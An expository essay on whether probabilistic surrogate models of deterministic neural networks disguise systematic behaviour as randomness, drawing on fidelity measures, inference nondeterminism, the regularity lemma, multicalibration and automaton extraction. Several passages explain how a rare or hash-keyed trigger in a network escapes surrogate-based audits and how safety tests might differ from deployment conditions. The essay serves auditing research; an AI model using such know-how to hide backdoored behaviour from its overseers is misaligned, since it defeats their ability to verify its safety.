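# Do Stochastic Surrogate Models Disguise Systematic Network Behaviour as Randomness?

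## Deterministic networks and the probabilistic models fitted to them

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers that represent an image, a loan application or a passage of text, combines them with many stored numbers called weights, and produces a label, a score or the next piece of text. The weights don't change after training, so the same input always produces the same output. Such a network is called a *deterministic network*. Language models, which people often think of as random, are also deterministic if the program running them always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or a fragment of one).

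A large deterministic network is still hard to understand, because nobody can read the rule it follows off its billions of weights. So researchers and auditors often fit a simpler model, called a *surrogate*, that imitates the network, and study that instead. Engineers do the same with physical systems. As *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (2022) explains, a surrogate lets them simulate effects without costly queries to the system itself. *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (2018) draws a similar comparison with the statistics of computer experiments, where a well-understood statistical model stands in for a complicated simulation.

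Researchers usually build surrogates for neural networks because the networks are hard to understand, and sometimes because access to them is limited. *CX-ToM* (2021) defines a surrogate as a simpler, interpretable model that approximates a complex one, and includes methods such as LIME, which fits a small linear formula around a single input. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) considers testers who can query a model but cannot see its internals. They train a surrogate on the queries and answers, then examine the surrogate, for instance to check whether a supplier's model obeys regulations. Other surrogates replace parts of a network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes this as the dominant remedy for internals that are hard to read. Researchers train a small network to reproduce what one layer does, using features that people can interpret, and study those features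 as a proxy for the model.

The usual score for a surrogate is its *fidelity*, meaning how often or how closely it matches the network. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write the error of a surrogate $E$ for a network $B$ as

$$L(E,B) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}[\ell(E(x),B(x))]$$

and the fidelity as $1 - L(E,B)$. If $\ell$ is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they agree, fidelity is just the share of inputs on which they agree. The easily overlooked part is $p(x)$, the *input distribution*, which is the rule by which test inputs are drawn. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match brackets and then squeezed part of their internal representation down to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns that had occurred in training, the squeezed version made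 nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, it deviated considerably. One surrogate therefore has many fidelities, one for each input distribution.

Whatever the surrogate gets wrong, input by input, is the *residual*: the difference between the network's behaviour and the surrogate's prediction of it.

### An example network

A made-up network small enough to check by hand shows how a residual comes to look random. The network takes 18 bits and outputs one. Its output is bit 1 XOR bit 2, which is 1 if those two bits differ and 0 if they match, except that it always outputs 1 when bits 3 to 18 are all 1. That all-ones pattern is a *trigger*, a specific input pattern that switches the network to different behaviour. The inputs are uniformly random, so all $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ possible inputs are equally likely.

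The network outputs 1 on 65,537 of the 131,072 inputs that start with a 0, and on the same number of those that start with a 1. A surrogate whose only input is bit 1 can therefore do no better than give the probability of a 1 as 0.500008 in either case, which is practically a fair coin. The network itself is deterministic, and the apparent randomness comes from bit 2, which the surrogate leaves out.

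A better surrogate computes the XOR but has no rule for the trigger. Only four of the 262,144 inputs contain the trigger. In two of those, the first two bits match, so the surrogate outputs 0 while the network outputs 1. The surrogate is therefore wrong on one input in 131,072, a fidelity of 99.9992 per cent. It contains no probabilities until its maker adds an error rate to describe these mistakes.

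A *stochastic surrogate* is a surrogate that represents part of the network's behaviour by probabilities or an error term. The probabilities can be transition probabilities. A network that reads its input piece by piece passes through a series of internal states, and one common simplification sorts those states into a few bins and counts how often the network moves from one bin to another. Suppose the example network read its bits in order, and the surrogate put the state after an initial 0 in the same bin as the state after an initial 1. The counts would correctly show that a second bit of 1 leads to an XOR of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, but the result would look random only because the bin merges two states that the network keeps separate.

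Other surrogates have an explicit error term. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) model a network's output near a given input as $y = \phi^T z + \epsilon$, where $\phi$ holds the weights of a linear formula, $z$ is a slightly altered copy of the input, and $\epsilon$ is a random draw from a bell curve. They describe $\epsilon$ as capturing the mismatch between the linear formula and the network. On the example network, leaving aside the trigger's tiny effect, the best linear formula gives every bit a weight of zero and always predicts one half. The error is then $+\tfrac12$ whenever the first two bits differ and $-\tfrac12$ whenever they match, so the term labelled noise contains the whole XOR rule. Some current methods have an error term that is not random. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), certain replacement models for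 language models reproduce the original exactly on a given prompt because "error nodes" absorb whatever the readable components fail to capture.

The remaining route is to predict a distribution. A Gaussian process, the standard surrogate for computer simulations, gives a bell curve for the output at each input. Without added noise, the bell curve has zero width at inputs already run and widens with distance from them. Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments*, argue for adding a constant noise term, the "nugget", which keeps some width everywhere, even when the simulation is deterministic. In one test, they fitted both versions to ten sampled points of a known curve, 100 times, with intervals that should have contained 90 per cent of the curve. With the nugget, the average was close to that. Without it, three quarters of the fits fell short by more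 than ten percentage points, and one contained only 6.5 per cent of the curve.

So treating a fixed rule as noise can help a surrogate represent its own errors more accurately. But the noise term can also hide behaviour that matters. In one of Gramacy and Lee's cases, a deterministic simulator starts badly and settles on a wrong solution for about 10 per cent of its inputs. A modeller who cares about the physical system is right to smooth those runs away, because the simulator is only a means of studying the physics. An auditor of a neural network is studying the network itself, and may be looking for the 10 per cent of inputs on which it behaves differently.

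### Four things that look like chance

People call AI systems random for several unrelated reasons, and only one of them, *token sampling*, involves deliberate randomness. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, and code called the decoder may then draw a token at random in those proportions. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) first write the resulting text as a draw, $Y \sim D(P(\cdot \mid S))$, where $S$ is the context, $P$ the model's probabilities and $D$ the decoding procedure. They then write it as $Y = D(P(\cdot \mid S), R)$, where $R$ is the state of the computer's pseudo-random number generator. If $R$ and the numerical conditions are held fixed, the same context always produces the same text. $P$ itself involves no randomness, because it is a fixed function of the context.

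A probability in a surrogate therefore does not necessarily disguise systematic behaviour. If a language model gives "heads" a probability of 0.5 after the words "the coin landed on", a surrogate that gives 0.5 has copied it correctly. But if the model gives some token a probability of 0.99 in half of all contexts and 0.01 in the other half, a surrogate that lumps the contexts together also gives 0.5 and loses the rule for when the token is likely. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the surrogate with the network's own probabilities in each context. A probability can also describe the inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study models that always take the top token, and note that such models are deterministic. When they estimate the chance that such a model produces a certain token, all of the randomness comes from drawing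 the inputs.

Because of *numerical variation*, a commercial language model set to always take the top token (temperature zero) may still answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Computers keep only so many digits, so rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces the changes in order to the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using the server at the moment. It rejects the popular explanation that the order varies by chance because the processor's many cores finish at unpredictable times. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor,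 gives results identical to the last bit.

The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of them.

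Anyone tallying the original answers would have put "New York City" at 0.8 per cent, and a stochastic surrogate would have stored that figure as a transition probability. The situation is the same as with bit 2. The output depends on the prompt and the batch together, and leaving the batch out turns a fixed dependence into a frequency. (Batch size is not the only omitted variable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics processors.)

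In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) conclude that the disturbance from these rounding differences is better described as a small set of arithmetic paths than as noise. They compared a small model's choices when it processed texts singly and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, all where the top two scores were nearly tied. Rerunning the texts singly changed nothing. When they varied the batch size, 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests one shared order of addition, and the effect vanished at certain text lengths.

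Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, goes further and argues that the errors in different outputs are correlated. His stronger evidence is that the top output never changed in 10,000 trials at one precision, although independent Gaussian noise of the measured size should have changed it in 1.36 per cent of them. His correlation measure is weaker evidence. It sums estimated correlations between 1,024 outputs, and with 10,000 trials even independent noise would score about 89 per cent, compared with the 9 and 47 per cent he reports. Sampling error can therefore be misread as structure here, whereas the usual worry is that structure is misread as randomness.

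Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that a model's internal values did not drift in any particular direction as batch size changed. Going from a batch of 4 to one of 16 moved them about as far as going from 4 to 8, as if each batch size were a fresh draw of rounding noise. Even so, in a common low-precision format, a quarter of the texts had diverged by the twentieth token after a change of batch size, while none diverged in a higher-precision format. Rounding differences therefore seem to have a definite cause but no consistent direction, and a probability describes them fairly well for someone who cannot observe the batch. It would no longer do so if batch size were correlated with something that mattered, for example if a company ran its safety tests one at a time and its customers' requests in large batches.

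The other two sources come from the surrogate and would exist even if the network ran on perfect arithmetic. *Sampling error* comes from fitting a surrogate on a limited number of random inputs. The bit-1 surrogate's estimate of the coin will typically be off by about 0.07 when fitted to 100 inputs, and by about 0.007 when fitted to 10,000. *Misfit* is the part of the residual that remains however many inputs one uses, either because the surrogate cannot express that part of the network's behaviour or because nobody fitted the surrogate to it. With a million inputs, the estimate of the coin is excellent, but a guess based on it is still wrong half the time. Slack and colleagues prove a version of this distinction for their linear surrogates. As the number of samples grows without limit, the uncertainty about the weights shrinks to zero, while the uncertainty in the error term approaches the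 bias of the linear formula.

In principle, one can tell the two apart by drawing more inputs and seeing which shrinks. In practice, the measured fidelity also has sampling error. A tester who tries the XOR surrogate on 10,000 random inputs has about a 93 per cent chance of finding no errors, and would then properly record a measured fidelity of 100 per cent.

### A weak and a strong form of the question

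In a weak sense, stochastic surrogates disguise systematic behaviour as randomness by construction. A model that discards information has to replace any rule that used the information with a frequency, as happened to bit 2. This is no cause for alarm, because simplifying means leaving things out. A weather forecast that gives a 30 per cent chance of rain likewise replaces the physics of clouds with a probability.

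The strong form of the claim is that a surrogate leads readers to believe either that no rule exists where one does, or that what the surrogate leaves unexplained is harmless. The bit-1 surrogate can lead to the first mistake and the XOR surrogate to the second.

Evidence for the first mistake would have to show that the leftover still looks random after the checks a reader could plausibly run. The theory of pseudorandomness describes outputs that follow a fixed rule but that an observer with limited computing power can't tell from coin tosses. Whether ordinary surrogates leave such leftovers is an empirical question. If adding one input variable makes the output deterministic again, as adding bit 2 does here, the rule was poorly disguised. For the second mistake, where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. An error rate of one in 131,072 is a nuisance when the errors are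 scattered over unrelated inputs, but it is more serious when they all share a single pattern, because anyone who knows the pattern can enter it at will. Average fidelity is the same in both cases. Researchers already face a version of this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, raises the question of whether finding no "deception circuits" in a proxy model justifies concluding that the original is safe.

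Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how readers respond to surrogates. They built a model for bail decisions that deliberately used race and gender, and fitted three surrogates to it, each with a fidelity between 97 and 99 per cent. They then showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of the surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of the students who saw the model itself, 9.1 per cent said yes, as did 10 per cent of those who saw the one surrogate that mentioned race and gender. For the two surrogates that left them out, the figures were 70 and 88 per cent, although the students had been warned that the explanations were only correlational.

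That is good evidence that a high-fidelity surrogate can mislead people about a systematic rule, though each group had only about ten students. It is weaker evidence about randomness, because the surrogates were lists of if-then rules without probabilities. They misled people because other features in the data could stand in for race and gender. The mistake was also avoidable. In a follow-up, six other participants could question the surrogate-building software themselves, for example about how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model.

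## What mathematics says about telling a rule from a coin

Whether a surrogate's errors look like coin tosses depends on which tests an observer runs. Theoretical computer science has an exact version of this idea. A *test* is a function $f$ that gives each input a number between 0 and 1. The simplest tests flag a group of inputs, giving 1 to its members and 0 to everything else. Let $g(x)$ be the network's output and $h(x)$ the surrogate's probability of a 1. The observer averages $f(x)(g(x)-h(x))$ over the input distribution. A positive average means that the network outputs 1 on the flagged inputs more often than the surrogate predicts, and a negative average means less often. The surrogate passes if the absolute value of the average is at most $e$, a tolerance the observer picks beforehand. All the tests an observer can run form a *test class*, $F$.

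### The regularity lemma

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that a fairly simple surrogate can always pass every test in the class, however complicated the network is. For any function $g$ with values between 0 and 1, any input distribution, any test class $F$ and any tolerance $e$ above zero, there is a function $h$ with

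$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))\big]\right| \le e \quad \text{for every } f \in F,$$

and $h$ combines only about $1/e^2$ of the tests. Its size depends on the tests and the tolerance, and not on $g$ at all. Later papers call this the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after a theorem of Endre Szemerédi that splits any large, dense graph into a few parts with random-looking connections between them.

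The proof is short, and it doubles as a recipe for building the surrogate. Start with the constant $h = \tfrac12$. The network's output is never more than $\tfrac12$ away from that, so the mean squared error is at most $\tfrac14$. If $h$ passes every test, stop. Otherwise pick a test $f$ that it fails, say with an average above $e$, and replace $h$ by $h + ef$. (If the average is below $-e$, subtract $ef$ instead.) The new squared error is

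$$\mathbb{E}[(g-h-ef)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2] - 2e\,\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)] + e^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2].$$

The middle term subtracts more than $2e^2$, because the test's average was above $e$. The last term adds at most $e^2$, because $f$ never exceeds 1. So the squared error falls by more than $e^2$ at every step. It began at $\tfrac14$ or less and can't go below zero, so there are at most $1/(4e^2)$ steps.

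After several additions, $h$ may rise above 1 or fall below 0, where it no longer makes sense as a probability. Trevisan and colleagues track the overflow separately. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, more simply cut $h$ back to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. Since $g$ lies in that range, the cut can only bring $h$ closer to it, so the squared error still falls.

Trevisan and colleagues stress that $h$ may disagree with the network on many inputs, but the tests can't separate the inputs where $h$ is too high from those where it is too low. They also prove that if $g$ only outputs 0 or 1, no test in $F$, used as a predictor of $g$, can have much less than half the average error of $h$. So if a coin passes every test, nothing in $F$ predicts the network well, though a predictor outside $F$ might.

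### The lemma on the example network

Suppose $F$ contains eighteen tests, one per bit, each flagging the inputs where its bit is 1. The constant $\tfrac12$ passes them all almost perfectly, so the network looks like a fair coin to this observer. The tests for bits 1 and 2 give an average of 1/262,144 and the other sixteen give 1/131,072, both entirely because of the trigger.

If we add a test that flags the inputs whose first two bits differ, it flags half of all inputs. The network outputs 1 on all of them while the surrogate predicts $\tfrac12$, so the average is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. With a tolerance of 0.1 the surrogate fails, so the recipe adds 0.1 to its prediction on the flagged inputs three times. If $F$ also contains the opposite test, the recipe then subtracts 0.1 on the remaining inputs three times and stops, well within the limit of 25 steps. The finished surrogate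 gives a probability of 0.8 where the first two bits differ and 0.2 where they match.

That surrogate is still probabilistic, even though the exact XOR rule is one of the tests. The remaining uncertainty comes only from the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, the two figures would be 0.98 and 0.02. So a surrogate can show randomness because its maker stopped fitting early, even when no variable is hidden and no test is missing.

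The trigger is harder to deal with. The XOR surrogate is wrong on two of 262,144 inputs, so no test can give an average above 1/131,072, not even one that flags exactly those two inputs. At any looser tolerance, the surrogate passes every test, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have to call the trigger noise if she judged by this average. She could tighten the tolerance below 1/131,072, but the limit on the number of steps would then rise above four billion, and it would take less work to list the network's outputs for all 262,144 inputs.

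Changing the input distribution works better, since the lemma holds for any distribution. If half the inputs contained the trigger, the XOR surrogate would be wrong on about a quarter of all inputs, and a test that flags those inputs would give $\tfrac14$. But to draw inputs that way, the auditor must already know or suspect the trigger. A richer test class is enough to expose the XOR rule, but no test class exposes the trigger when the inputs are uniformly random and the tolerance is realistic.

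### Multicalibration

The lemma's condition also has a weakness unrelated to rare inputs. A surrogate that outputs bit 3 XOR bit 4 with complete certainty passes all eighteen single-bit tests at a tolerance of 1/131,072, yet it agrees with the network on only about half of all inputs, which is no better than guessing. It passes because the tests compare only averages, and the surrogate and the network both output 1 about half the time in any group of inputs that a single bit picks out.

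Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that the lemma's condition is identical to one from research on fair prediction. There the tests are groups of people, and a predictor is *multiaccurate* if its predictions are right on average for every group on a list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stronger condition in that field, *multicalibration*, in 2018. It requires the averages to match separately for each value the surrogate outputs. In every group, for example, the network must output 1 for about 80 per cent of the inputs to which the surrogate gives a probability of 0.8. The wrong-XOR surrogate fails because only half the inputs it marks as certain to give a 1 do so. The constant $\tfrac12$ passes. Multicalibration therefore rules out false confidence but does not require the surrogate to find the rule.

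The main theorem about multicalibration is the closest mathematics comes to justifying stochastic surrogates. For any network $g$ and any fixed set of tests, one can sort the inputs into about $1/e$ pieces so that within each piece the tests can't distinguish the network from a single coin with a fixed bias. The sorting procedure uses about $1/e^2$ tests.

However, the theorem does not cover pieces that contain less than some share $\gamma$ of the inputs, and Casacuberta and colleagues note that these pieces can add up to a share of about $\gamma/e$. The inputs with the trigger are 1/65,536 of the total, so a piece containing only them would be exempt unless $\gamma$ were even smaller. In a larger piece, they would be averaged with the other inputs. Suppose one piece contains the inputs whose first two bits differ and the other contains those whose first two bits match. In the matching piece,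 the network outputs 1 on two of 131,072 inputs, and the surrogate replaces it with a coin that comes up 1 with probability 1/65,536. That frequency is correct, but it does not show that the two inputs share a pattern.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, found that multicalibration can also fail to detect a rule that covers every input. Their example uses a square grid, say 100 by 100, where a cell's outcome is 1 if its column number is no larger than its row number. The surrogate ignores the column and gives each cell a probability of its row number divided by 100, which is the share of ones in that row. There are 100 tests, and test $k$ flags the cells in row $k$ that contain a 1. Every row therefore has a test that separates its ones from its zeros perfectly. But each test covers only one row in a hundred, so its error, by the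 paper's measure, is at most 0.005. A stricter form of multicalibration uses the best test for each row and averages over the rows, and the surrogate fails it with an error of about a third. The surrogate can still pass the ordinary form because its error is divided among many tests, each of which falls below the tolerance.

The observer's access to the surrogate also matters. *Outcome indistinguishability*, which Dwork and Tankala summarise, ranks these conditions by this access. If the tests use only the input and the outcome, passing them amounts to multiaccuracy. If they also use the surrogate's probability for that input, passing them amounts to multicalibration. At higher levels, the tests may query the surrogate on other inputs or read its code.

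People seldom build surrogates using the procedure in the proof, but in theory ordinary training leads to something similar. According to *Supersimulators*, the neural network with the lowest squared error among all those of a given size is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. The reasoning resembles the proof above. If the network were not multicalibrated, a somewhat larger one could have noticeably lower squared error, and the error can drop that much only so many times. The result applies to the true minimum, which real training may not reach.

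An observer can sometimes avoid this problem by running tests much more powerful than the surrogate. Trevisan and colleagues show that for any size limit, there is a function that no surrogate within the limit can imitate without being exposed by a moderately larger test. But Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, show that every function also has a *supersimulator*, a probabilistic imitation that passes tests polynomially larger than itself. The two results are compatible because the supersimulator's size may depend on the function. The recipe produces a supersimulator if it allows much larger tests after each step. With a tolerance of 0.1, the squared error can fall only about 33 times, so the larger tests eventually find nothing.

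This result is mainly theoretical. For tests whose size is up to the hundredth power of the surrogate's, the earlier paper guarantees only that the surrogate's size stays below $n^{10^{300}}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits. Still, it means that passing far stronger tests at a fixed tolerance does not prove that a surrogate contains the network's rule.

The 2026 paper also shows what an efficient tester can learn from a small number of random inputs and the network's outputs on them. Up to a small margin of error, the tester can settle only questions whose answer depends on the network's average output in each part of some easily computable partition of the inputs. For those questions, a table of coins, one per part, works as well as the network. Whether a network has a rare trigger is not such a question, because adding or removing the trigger hardly changes any average.

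### Rules that no efficient test can find

In the examples so far, someone who knows where to look can expose the rule with little computation. Cryptography depends on rules that seem impossible to expose this way. A *pseudorandom generator* is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that no polynomial-time program (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) can tell this string from $n$ coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. The generator in Jax, a software library for machine learning, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Nobody has proved that true pseudorandom generators exist. Their existence depends on that of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.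 Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but this is also unproven.

Such strings are unpredictable as well as random-looking, and the two properties are equivalent. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) starts from Andrew Yao's version of this equivalence for short outputs. In that version, if no efficient program can guess the output better than chance, then no efficient test can tell it from random bits, and vice versa.

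Hu and Vadhan's theorem covers outputs that are only partly predictable. One could model such an output with the best predictor that runs efficiently, or with the most random distribution that efficient tests can't rule out. Hu and Vadhan prove that, for a fixed limit on the tests, these are the same distribution. The best efficient surrogate is therefore always as random as the tests allow, so even if it shows a network's output as highly random, it isn't necessarily poorly fitted.

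Finzi and colleagues split what an observer sees into a learnable part and a random part. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$ and assign probabilities to the data $X$, they take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount that still looks random. The output of a pseudorandom generator has only $k$ bits of entropy for an observer with unlimited time, who can try every seed. For a polynomial-time observer it has nearly $n$ bits, and almost no epiplexity.

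One of their experiments uses cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed table with eight entries sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models on 100 million tokens of data to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. With the table called rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result. With rule 54 they kept improving slowly as training went on, which counts as high epiplexity. With rule 30 they made no progress at all, so the outputs had the maximum time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. All three automata are deterministic, and they differ only in their eight-entry tables. (Chaotic systems also mix the two parts: their exact state soon becomes unpredictable, but an observer can still learn how often they visit each region.)

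Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's outputs as intractable to predict with limited computation. That matches how their trained networks performed, but a short program can get every output right with 48 × 64 = 3,072 look-ups in the table. Time-bounded entropy covers all fast programs, so its true value for rule 30, given the starting row, is zero. The measured value is high because the search only covered neural networks, and the paper presents its measurements as upper bounds and proxies. In a separate experiment with eight steps instead of 48, a model did learn to predict rule 30 as well as is theoretically possible. The 48-step failure is a warning to anyone who uses a neural network as a surrogate, because the model learned nothing from 100 million tokens produced by a rule that fits on one line.

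A variation of the experiment separates missing information from missing computation. Rule 30 ran for four steps on 32 cells, and the first $h$ cells of the starting row were hidden from the model. The model's loss, which measures how many bits of the result it can't predict, settled at $h$. This is the same problem as bit 2 in the example network, with each hidden cell adding one bit of apparent randomness. But the training needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$, as if the model had to try all $2^h$ possible starting rows and discard those that didn't fit. If training had stopped earlier, the loss would have been higher than $h$. More training would have removed only the excess, and the loss at that point would not have shown how large the excess was.

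### A case where the coin is right

Sometimes it is correct to treat a fixed rule as chance. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 scrambled-looking bits. Suppose someone wants to know how often the model produces one particular output. Finding even a single input that does so is computationally infeasible, so no search will help. Yet treating the output as 256 coin tosses immediately gives a frequency of $2^{-256}$. The same assumption gives frequencies that are easy to check, for instance that about one hash in 1,024 begins with ten zeros. Every output follows from the input, and the stochastic surrogate still gets the frequencies right. (Wu and Hilton use the case to argue for methods of estimating rare outputs that don't have to find one first.)

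The hash isn't random to anyone who has the input, however, because they can compute it in a fraction of a second. A test that computes the hash and flags the inputs whose hash begins with a 1 exposes the coin model of the first bit with an average of $\tfrac14$, just as the two-bit test did for the example network. An auditor who can run a network can always use it as a test of this kind, by running it alongside the surrogate to compute the residual on any input. With a hash function, however, she can't find a simpler rule that predicts the residuals, or find an input that produces a particular one.

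A correct frequency also doesn't show who can make the output happen. Imagine a larger version of the example network that switches behaviour when the hash of its input equals a stored value. Under the coin model, the chance of a switch would be $2^{-256}$, which is reasonable for random inputs. But whoever built the network could have chosen a secret input and stored its hash, which would let them cause the switch every time.

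### What "noise" can mean

These results suggest a definition. A residual is noise relative to a test class, a tolerance and an input distribution if no test in the class gives an average above the tolerance on inputs drawn from that distribution. By this definition, the XOR rule is noise to an observer limited to single-bit tests, and the trigger is noise to any observer with uniform inputs and a tolerance of one in a thousand.

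The question of whether surrogates disguise rules as randomness becomes empty under an absolute definition of randomness, rather than under one that lets a residual be noise to some observers and a rule to others. Finzi and colleagues review the classic absolute definition, by Per Martin-Löf, in which an infinite sequence is random only if no program can compress its opening stretches by more than a fixed amount. No sequence that a program can compute meets that standard. A program can always compute the residual of a deterministic network by running the network and the surrogate, so the residual would never count as random and every stochastic surrogate would be a disguise.

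Although the definition is relative, anyone can check its results. On the example network, the constant $\tfrac12$ passes eighteen single-bit tests and fails one of the 153 tests that compare two bits. Different observers can't contradict each other if they use the same inputs and tolerance. Adding tests to a class may expose a hidden rule, but it never hides one that a test has already exposed.

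Rules also differ in how much extra effort they take to find. For the XOR rule, 153 more tests are enough. Solving linear equations would reveal the XOR of any unknown set of the 18 bits from about two dozen random inputs. For a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed, nobody knows a method much better than trying the seeds. The strong claim about surrogates is therefore far more worrying if their residuals resemble the XOR rule than if they resemble the generator. In the XOR case, a reader who accepts the word "noise" has missed something that was easy to discover.

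The objection is partly right, because nobody can certify that a residual is noise to all efficient observers. Even for pseudorandom generators, that claim rests on a conjecture. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin also implies that any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits according to Finzi and colleagues, beyond which no proof can show that a particular string is incompressible. Failing a single test, on enough inputs to exclude sampling error, proves that a surrogate has missed some regularity, but passing any number of tests rules out only the regularities that those tests could have found, at that tolerance and on those inputs.

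## Automata built by grouping a network's hidden states

Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary surrogates leave behind rules as easy to find as the XOR. Networks that read sequences are a good place to start, because one way of simplifying them turns fixed behaviour into probabilities, and anyone with access to the network's internals can see how this happens and try to reverse it.

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it calculates a new *hidden state*, a list of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the symbol. Its output depends only on the current hidden state. A *finite automaton* works the same way but has a fixed number of states, so a table can list each state's output and the next state for each symbol.

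If the example network read its bits in order, an automaton with six states could reproduce it exactly. It needs a starting state, one state for each value of bit 1, one for when the first two bits differ, and two for when they match. Of those two, one is for when every later bit has been 1, and the other is for when a later bit has been 0.

### From hidden states to probabilities

Methods for turning a recurrent network into an automaton share four steps, according to Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*. They run the network on many sequences and record its hidden states. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, often with a clustering algorithm that groups nearby points. They treat each region as one state and tabulate the moves between regions, and they merge states that behave alike. A stochastic version of the table contains

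$$P(q' \mid q, x) = \frac{N(q,x,q')}{N(q,x)},$$

where $N(q,x)$ is the number of times the network read symbol $x$ while in region $q$, and $N(q,x,q')$ is the number of those times it moved to region $q'$. If all the hidden states in a region move to the same place, the entry is 1. If the region holds hidden states with different futures, the entries are fractions, and the automaton looks random.

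In an example from *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006), a network with two hidden units read the strings "ba", "dii" and "guuu", repeated in random order, and learned to predict the next letter. Only the vowels are predictable, so Jacobsson used a single output symbol for "some consonant". When all the hidden states are grouped into one region, the table shows the network predicting another "u" after a "u" with probability of about 0.7, and a consonant with probability 0.3. In fact, the network always predicts another "u" after the first and second "u", and a consonant after the third. Three rounds of splitting and merging regions produced an automaton with three states and every probability equal to 0 or 1.

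Some methods search outwards from the network's starting state and test each symbol from every region they reach. Jacobsson notes that the resulting automaton is guaranteed to be deterministic, so it never contains fractions. If a region contains states with different futures, these methods still give it one definite rule, which is wrong for some of those states, and there is no fraction to show the reader that something is missing.

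### Networks that no finite grouping makes predictable

Kolen (1993) objected to the whole approach in *Fool's Gold*. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input, and hidden states that lie close together needn't meet that condition. His example is a network with three hidden units and no input, which outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. All gave A at the start and B one step later, and their outputs first differed at the seventh step. By the fiftieth, the points had spread over the whole region the network visits. An automaton that treats the ball as one state has to use probabilities for the later outputs, although each point's outputs are fully determined.

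Kolen also lists an even simpler system, whose state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. At each step $x$ becomes $4x(1-x)$, and the output is A if $x$ is below 0.5 and B if it is above. Starting from 0.3, the values are 0.3, 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321, 0.872 and 0.448, which gives the record ABBBAAABA. Starting from 0.301 gives the same first eight letters, but the ninth is B because the ninth value is 0.719.

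A change of variable shows why the record looks like fair coin tosses. If $x = \sin^2(\pi u/2)$, with $u$ also between 0 and 1, then each step replaces $u$ with $2u$ when $u$ is below one half, and with $2(1-u)$ otherwise. The cut between A and B is still at one half. Each half of the range is stretched over the whole range, so if $u$ starts out uniformly random, it is uniformly random again at the next step, whichever letter came first. Every string of $n$ letters therefore has a probability of exactly $2^{-n}$. This is stronger than pseudorandomness, because someone who sees only the letters can't predict the next one better than chance, even with unlimited computing power.

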